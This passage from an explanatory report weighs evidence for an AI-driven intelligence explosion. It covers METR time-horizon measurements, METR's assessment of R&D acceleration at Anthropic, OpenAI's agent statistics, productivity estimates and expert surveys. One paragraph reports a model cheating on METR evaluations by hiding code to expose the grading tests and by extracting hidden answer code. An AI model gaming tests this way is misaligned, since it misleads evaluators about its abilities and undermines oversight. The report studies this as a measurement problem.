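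One can accept the long-run acceleration without accepting Kurzweil's conclusion. Korotayev finds that simple mathematical curves describe the growth of complexity over billions of years surprisingly well, but he thinks the date at which the curves reach infinity more probably marks a turning point, after which the pace of change will gradually slow.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

Anyone who forecasts from history has to decide which past events self-improving AI resembles. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem, and the choice can determine the forecast. If AI resembles the arrival of farming and industry, it could multiply the growth rate a hundredfold, but if it resembles the arrival of electricity, companies will need decades to learn to use AI, and growth may hardly change.

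People who choose the same historical events can still disagree about how likely another transition is. Hanson's two great transitions, to farming and to industry, happened within about 12,000 years, which is a rate of less than 2% per century. But if the chance of a transition depends on how much the economy has grown since the last one, the next is already due, because output has doubled more times under industry than it did under hunting or farming.

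Forecasters often call a prediction an "outside view" if it is based on similar past cases rather than the details of the present one. Roodman warns against treating this as a simple choice, because the smooth curve and the sequence of jumps are both outside views. He notes that a comparison with bacteria, which stop growing when their food runs out, is also an outside view.

One reasonable response is to give each comparison some weight. Suppose someone gives a 20% weight to comparisons that imply a 50% chance of explosive growth this century, and an 80% weight to comparisons that imply a 2% chance. The combined probability is 11.6%, and 10 percentage points of that come from the comparisons that this person thinks are probably wrong. Most of the disagreement is then about the weights, which cannot be derived from history.

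The causes of past growth are a better guide than superficial resemblance to how much weight each historical comparison deserves. Despite his negative results, Nordhaus rejects the comparison with steam and electricity, which multiplied human work without replacing human intelligence. In his example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none removes any limit on that ratio. For AI research, the comparison with electricity fits as long as people still have to choose the problems and judge the results. If AI can do that too, Kremer's loop becomes the closer comparison, with AI systems in place of a growing population.

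## Tests of AI on research tasks

One way to test whether AI can do researchers' work is to give it research tasks under controlled conditions and compare its results with those of skilled people.

People cite rising scores on tests of AI research tasks as evidence for three claims. The most modest is that AI is getting better at tasks like those in the tests. A stronger claim is that AI could do AI research with little human help, and the strongest is that this research would improve AI enough to keep progress accelerating. The evidence for the first claim is very good, but the other two each need separate evidence.

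### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR runs the best-known tests, using a method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Most benchmarks report the share of questions a model gets right, which is hard to relate to real work. METR instead estimates a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

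1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people need.
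4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon.

The curve has a simple formula:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)**

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on an 8-hour task, 80% on a 2-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task.

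A time horizon of 8 hours refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, not as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. In a typical long task, such as debugging a complicated system, each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

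### The November 2026 results

In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these figures for METR with a new set of tasks. Some of the new tasks take people far longer than the original ones, and others are more open-ended.

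On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, compared with just over threefold at the earlier rate. The models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks.

This is strong evidence that AI is improving quickly at such work, but weaker evidence that the improvement is speeding up, because the tasks changed between the two measurements. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, it found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included.

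The human times matter less for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed METR's data with allowances for failed human attempts and uncertain times, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. The re-analysis did not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong.

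*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a different distortion in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. This could make some of the early progress look more impressive than it was. It cannot explain the growth since March 2025, because the best models had already passed the 30-minute mark by then.

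### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR's earlier tasks became too easy for the models. If an agent completes nearly every task in the set, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is longer than any task in the set, and small choices in fitting the curve have large effects on the estimate. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, around a central estimate of about 12 hours. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

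Longer tasks help, but timing people on them takes a lot of work. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could really be 12 hours or 62. Counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that some professionals fail is harder than the times of the successful ones suggest.

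Models also cheat on these tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark the final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts. Counting a successful cheat as a success overstates the model's ability to do the task, but counting it as a failure may understate that ability, because the model might have solved the task without a shortcut.

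Tasks that need judgment are the hardest to score. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Tidy tasks and 50% success

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would not show how well the tasks represent research. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from METR's results about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR's original tasks involved no other people or agents, seldom required careful use of a limited resource, and rarely penalized mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people.

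METR itself had listed these differences from real work. It says that its professionals average about five years of relevant experience but start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee or freelancer would. An employee who already knows the project would probably be faster, so a 2-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do whatever such an employee does in two hours. METR also found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

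These are large concessions about the size of the horizons, but they do not make the trend meaningless. A model that can complete a tidy 27-hour task can do something no model could in early 2025. Witkin's objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that AI can replace researchers than against the claim that it is improving.

Automatic scoring creates a further problem, because tasks that a computer can score are also easier to train models on. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and a computer can give those rewards automatically when it can check the answers. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found faster progress concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress may have been slower elsewhere. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's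 agents succeeded only 46% of the time on research tasks from its own work that would take a person two to four hours.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar and that METR's graph covers only software, not general intelligence. METR replies that the 80% horizon is shorter but has grown at a very similar rate. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short. For example, with h at 8 hours and b at 1, the formula gives a 99% chance of success only on tasks of about five minutes, so a few faulty tasks could easily distort the result.

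METR also explains that a model with a 50% success rate can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Reliability matters less when someone can easily check the result. An agent that proposes faster code is useful even if half its proposals fail, as long as a quick test can identify the failures. But if a project has ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and nobody can detect errors along the way, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. With a 99% chance of success at each step, it would succeed about 90% of the time.

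The objection that these tests cover only software is right about general intelligence. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen, and only about two minutes for making coffee. But AI researchers spend much of their time on software, and a software intelligence explosion would not require AI to do physical tasks like making coffee.

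### Research without an answer key

METR's November update included some tasks closer to the parts of research that tidy tests leave out. In one, models had to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America reports that the METR researchers who judged the designs considered none of them useful. But METR graded newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

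Designing a good test requires deciding what is worth measuring, so poor results here count against the claim that AI could run a research programme. But results improved within a year, so it is risky to assume the weakness is permanent.

Research engineering is easier to score because researchers can often measure whether a change makes training faster. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning problems and the same amount of time. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts narrowly won, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents made quick progress at first but gained little from extra time.

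METR has since proposed a version of this comparison based on money, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. AI is the better value on budgets smaller than this, and the human on larger ones. The cost of AI includes the computing power for its experiments, so an agent cannot outperform a human just by running huge numbers of them.

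METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that people spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1% speed-up. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

Six AI models started from the 78th record, each with a budget of up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 found real improvements of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when checked. For $10,000, humans would achieve an estimated improvement of about 4%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so the best AI was good value for small improvements but not for a sustained effort. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI ideas could in principle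 go into the project, though many were not very original.

These models were behind the leading ones by November. METR (2026) used a budget version of the speedrun in September, as one of five tasks in its evaluation of Opus 5.5. The contest is also an unusual kind of research, since people had already found the easy improvements and the goal never changes. An agent might do better on a new problem, where more easy improvements remain, or worse on one where it has to set the goal itself.

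### When experienced developers used AI

A model can do well on isolated tasks without saving people much time at work, because they have to explain what they want and check the result. METR tested this in a randomized trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Otherwise, developers might have used AI mainly on tasks that suited it, which would have biased the comparison.

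The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. The trial tested early-2025 tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, used by developers who knew their projects extremely well. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because the fourfold productivity gain that engineers at Anthropic reported is also a self-assessment. The tools are much better now, so the engineers may be right that they have become more productive, but the trial is a reason to distrust the exact number.

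METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results the following February. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. Both confidence intervals included no effect. METR (2026) also considered the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

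This probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the rest, the trial will show no benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. Working time had become difficult to measure too, because a developer might start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but could not say by how much. It has since explored other methods, such as automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave.

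### From better scores to a self-sustaining loop

If AI could pass all these tests, including the ones that need judgment, AI research might become largely automated. But passing them would not show that progress would keep accelerating, because the tests don't measure how much a model's work improves the next model.

Human researchers with fast-growing budgets could produce the rise in time horizons without a feedback loop, and Tadepalli attributed more than half of the growth to extra compute. A shorter doubling time does not identify the cause either, because companies may have spent more, found a better training method or received more help from AI.

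A more relevant experiment would give successive models the same research problems and the same budget for experiments. Suppose one model finds changes that make training 10% more efficient, and the company uses them to train its successor. If the successor finds a further 12% from the same budget, the improvements more than offset the growing difficulty of the problem. If it finds only 6%, they do not, even if the successor has a much longer time horizon. The experimenters would also have to train the successor with no more compute than the first model, to be able to tell whether better software or extra chips produced the gain.

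## Measurements from inside AI companies

If AI research began to sustain its own acceleration, the earliest signs would appear in AI companies' records, which show how fast unreleased models are improving, how much compute went into them and who did the work. Until 2026, outsiders saw almost none of these records. That year, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, and OpenAI began publishing figures on how its researchers use AI agents.

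### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. According to thezvi, who quotes the report at length, they saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

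The scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varies more widely than this interval when METR makes different methodological choices.

METR's overall judgment is less precise than the index figure. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But they disagreed among themselves, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were less sure how much the speed-up applies to broader, less clearly defined work.

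The result depends heavily on models that the public cannot use. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Anthropic's own estimate, in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's estimate is higher because it includes the newer models. Thezvi writes that without those models, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

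The measured acceleration depends as much on the baseline as on the recent models. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the index rose by 10 points a year in that period and by 19 points a year afterwards, the later pace is 1.9 times the earlier one. But if a normal pace would have been 13 points a year, the later pace is only about 1.5 times normal. Naam says in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its rivals.

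OpenAI's figures give some support to this suspicion. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's best models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the index since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, which is far from double, though the comparison is rough because the two periods overlap and the indices may differ. The fastest progress at one company can therefore be a poor guide to the whole industry.

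Even if the figure of 1.9 were reliable, it could reflect a one-time boost. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and lists them among the reasons it may have underestimated the speed-up.

### Separating AI from other causes

Anthropic trains its newer models with more compute than its older ones, which explains part of its progress. But compute can explain the acceleration only if it started growing faster. If training compute had tripled every year throughout, it would have added roughly the same number of index points each year, and something else would have had to produce the extra points. METR saw the company's training records and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

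This finding does not cover spending on chips for experiments or for running the agents that help a company's researchers. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their result and METR's can both be true if the extra money went into something other than training.

METR then considered hiring, new data and research breakthroughs. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but METR thinks they cannot explain how long it has lasted. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, though it calls this figure very uncertain.

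The 80% is AI's share of the speed-up, not of all progress. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20. AI would account for 8 of the 10 extra points, and without it the index would rise by 12 points a year. On this reading, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, less than the doubling in the headlines.

People still run the research. Staff told METR that AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting them, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarized METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The feedback loop METR measured therefore still involved people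 in every cycle.

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months, including limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, and data. It found no significant bottleneck, but it is not confident in this conclusion and changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information.

### Evidence that readers cannot check

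Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had submitted about 100 pages. The removed material included most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate and the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which of them depended on removed evidence.

McCandlish accepted that the deletions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress.

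Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR, which says that the public must rely on its judgment more than is ideal. There are good reasons to trust it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to models and let it use them for free. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming its own forecast.

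Honest researchers can still misread the data, however. METR says that much of the deleted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Other researchers can't test the alternatives because only the index scores are public, and these support the estimate of speed but provide little evidence about its cause. The public evidence is therefore much stronger for a speed-up of roughly 1.9 than for the claim that AI caused four-fifths of it.

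### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has committed to stronger security and closer monitoring of its research once AI dramatically accelerates its progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this condition is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

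In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that put the company below that line. AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, Benzinga (2026) reported. Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

METR also read a private version, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a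 low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. It also said that the public version understated the acceleration.

The measurement is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. "Not yet a factor of two" was a defensible description of the central estimate, but it suggested to readers that the figure was safely below two, which the private figures did not show.

Anthropic changed its position on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which the company determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. According to the technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, that model had not met the threshold, though this conclusion was somewhat uncertain. Both statements can be true because the test counts expected progress as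 well as observed progress. McCandlish had also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may soon be able to. The company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. If using one model to develop the next takes three months, the pause lengthens that cycle by about 15%. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot verify such a pause, since safety work is exempt and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

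### What OpenAI's agents do all day

OpenAI has published less about its overall speed but more about the tasks its agents complete. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight hours.

These tasks come from ordinary research, which avoids the problem of tidy test questions but creates others. OpenAI explains in its September report that an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, that the human working times are estimates, and that the company left out sessions with an unclear outcome. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the improvement may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. These changes could make the improvement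 look larger if researchers learn to pick tasks that suit the agents, or smaller if they trust better agents with harder tasks.

Success depends greatly on the kind of work, as figures from the November report show.

| Task | Completed by agents on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
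| Writing code for running models and serving them to users | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run spares a researcher tedious work, but it does not decide what to train. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates by broad category of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents also produce work that looks finished but contains mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

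OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be consistent with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day because the goal allows for human direction. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

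In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. By October, each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, up from 0.5 in May. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. Running time is a poor measure of useful work, though, because an agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still adds a full workday to the total.

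The agents appear to remove obstacles for researchers. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken down, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers who run experiments now run more of them each, although OpenAI notes that it also has much more compute.

Agents still contribute few of the main ideas, and high-level planning makes up only a tiny part of their output. OpenAI asked its staff where the central ideas behind two recent models came from. Staff credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some researchers on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had developed ideas with the coding agent Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers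 on later training and on safety still credited people with every idea they named.

These answers are anecdotes from people judging their own work, but they address the right question, because AI that only executes human ideas can speed up research only until good ideas run short. One of the pretraining researchers had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

### Naam's gap

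Naam argues that data like these discredit the forecasts of an imminent singularity. He finds that the time horizon at 80% success on real research work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with one of its Gemini models. Time horizons estimated from capability scores are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots by a factor of more than 100. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks or the scenario implied.

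Part of the gap was known in advance. An expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast as the newcomers in METR's tests, so adjusting for this could shrink a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Naam credits METR and the *AI 2027* team with pointing this out, but he considers the remaining gap serious.

The choice of an 80% success rate matters more. Suppose an agent has a time horizon of eight hours at 50% success and two hours at 80%. If 15% of the requests it receives are too vague for anyone to fulfil, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon falls from two hours to 30 minutes. Its 50% horizon falls only to 5.6 hours. Naam has adjusted OpenAI's figure for vague requests and faulty tools, and says the uncertainty does not change his conclusions much.

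OpenAI's two pairs of success rates suggest that the 50% horizon has grown much faster than the 80% horizon. Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to them gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16 over the same period. The calculation is crude, since it extends the curves to tasks far shorter than the two-hour tasks they are based on. It fits Naam's finding of slow growth but limits what that finding means, because the agents were getting much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones.

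How reassuring the gap is depends on which of these trends continues. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At METR's benchmark rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, real performance would reach today's benchmark level in a year and a half. At five months per doubling, it would take about two years, and at the pace of the 80% horizon, about eight years.

Naam's evidence is strong against the claim that AI is about to run research by itself, but much weaker against METR's finding. Reliability matters less when people direct the agents and check their results, and most of the acceleration at Anthropic reportedly came from this kind of assistance.

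### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Staff at AI companies report much larger gains than any measurement of progress shows. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used its strongest internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

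The code figure is easier to discount. Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the real gain because it measures quantity, not quality. When code becomes easier to produce, people also write programs they would not have bothered with before.

METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains are not the same as company-wide gains. In the spring, when reviewing an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey, objecting to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. METR's trial with software developers is another reason for caution, because the developers felt faster while AI was slowing them down.

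"12 times" can also mean different things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain to mean that AI is as useful as letting every employee do four hours of work in each hour, on everything from coding to meetings. The essay described a gain of that size as very unlikely at the time. Employees who answer a quick poll may instead be thinking of the tasks on which AI helps most.

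Even if the 12-fold figure is accurate, research as a whole may be only about twice as fast. In a 100-day project, for example, people might work for 55 days and wait 45 days for experiments to finish. If AI made their work 12 times as fast, it would take less than five days, but the project would still take almost 50.

Cotra reaches a similar result with a different calculation, which lets extra labour partly replace experiments. AI progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each used to supply half of that progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, since ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. Software progress depends on both labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important and only labour increases, labour must rise ninefold, the square of the threefold speed-up. Under a range of plausible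 assumptions, Cotra estimates that labour must rise four- to ninefold, then raises the estimate to perhaps tenfold because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

The two calculations agree about the present and disagree sharply about what comes next.

| Labour speed-up | Pace of progress if experiments cannot be hurried | Pace if labour can partly replace experiments |
|---|---|---|
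| 4 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 100 times | 2.2 times | 5.5 times |
| Unlimited | 2.2 times | no limit |

A twofold speed-up in 2026 cannot show whether Anthropic has already had nearly all the acceleration it could get, as in the project with fixed waiting times, or most of it is still to come, as in Cotra's model.

Cotra finds it striking that the tenfold estimate is so close to the staff's own figure of 12. The agreement is weak evidence, because the estimate comes from a rough model and the staff's figure comes from polls that METR distrusts. A survey at OpenAI suggests a much smaller number. The company asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If 60 people with agents can do as much as 100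 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. If the same team with agents could do as well on 70% of its compute, the multiplier is about 1.4 under Cotra's assumption that labor and compute are equally important.

That survey has faults too. People may hesitate to give up colleagues even in a hypothetical question, and some may have assumed they could still use older agents. Still, a researcher who really did 12 days' work in one day should be willing to give up far more than 40% of the team. Either the gains at OpenAI are much smaller than at Anthropic, or staff at one of the companies have badly misjudged their gains. The quick polls are more likely to be wrong. If they are, something besides AI labour must explain more of Anthropic's speed-up than METR believes, or labour must matter more to progress than Cotra assumes.

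Tom's Hardware reports on an internal Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Overall progress did not speed up nearly as much.

### Near automation, uncertain explosion

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes two conclusions that METR's report can support. The first is that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, and the second is that progress would then keep accelerating. He moved strongly toward the first because AI was both better at research and improving faster than he had realized. He moved only moderately toward the second.

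Davidson analyses a feedback loop with compute held fixed. More capable AI supplies more research labour, which raises total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI. The evidence is best for the link from capability to labour. At Anthropic, a moderate rise in capability scores brought a large rise in useful labour, so Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he previously thought.

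He is less impressed by the report's evidence on labour and total effort. The most severe view of compute bottlenecks implies that extra labour should make little difference while compute grows at its usual rate, and a doubling of speed is strong evidence against that view. But Davidson always thought it more plausible that compute would become a bottleneck later, and the doubling does not rule this out, as the project with fixed waiting times illustrates. The doubling also does not show how much progress depends on improvements that help only in larger training runs. METR did not find bottlenecks, which is some evidence against both a later bottleneck and a heavy dependence on such improvements, though METR does not rely on this finding much.

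Davidson slightly raised his estimate of how much capability a given amount of effort produces, because some of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which made improvements easier to find than before. Anyone who thinks that AI contributed little to Anthropic's speed-up needs another explanation for it. If the explanation is that research became more productive, that also strengthens the loop. A sceptic can avoid this conclusion only by attributing the speed-up to inputs such as spending or by questioning the measurement, for instance because Anthropic was catching up.

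Davidson concludes that an explosion "could go either way". He expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if it never accelerates further, and thinks society is unprepared even for that. Later measurements could narrow the uncertainty about an explosion. Another AI-driven doubling of Anthropic's research labour, from nine to 18 times the old level, would raise the pace of progress from 2.0 to only 2.1 times the old rate if experiments cannot be sped up, and to 2.6 times if labour can partly replace them.

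## Expert surveys, dated forecasts and their record

Davidson's conclusion that an explosion "could go either way" is a judgement. He had models and measurements to draw on, but no formula for weighing them. Somebody has to combine the evidence, and people who know a subject well can allow for things that nobody has measured. But judgement is hard to check. An opinion adds to the other evidence only if the person knows something that others don't, or has forecast similar things well before. The opinions of a thousand people who have all read the same paper may add little to the evidence in that paper.

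### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, inviting people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. It asks some of them how likely it is that a particular argument for rapid technological progress is broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

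*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median answer was "about even", or 41–60%, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But individual answers varied widely. In the full 2016 results, given in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29% of respondents gave the argument more than a 60% chance, while half gave it 40% or less.

Respondents also estimated how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the median answer was 10% within two years of that point and 60% within thirty. Grace and colleagues conclude that the typical respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but considered it a substantial possibility.

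Respondents gave the argument an even chance but vastly superhuman AI within two years only a 10% chance, partly because different people answered the two questions. Each participant saw only one of three related questions, and in 2023 just 299 of the 2,778 respondents judged the argument. The argument is also only that the loop *could* speed up technology, and it allows five years instead of two.

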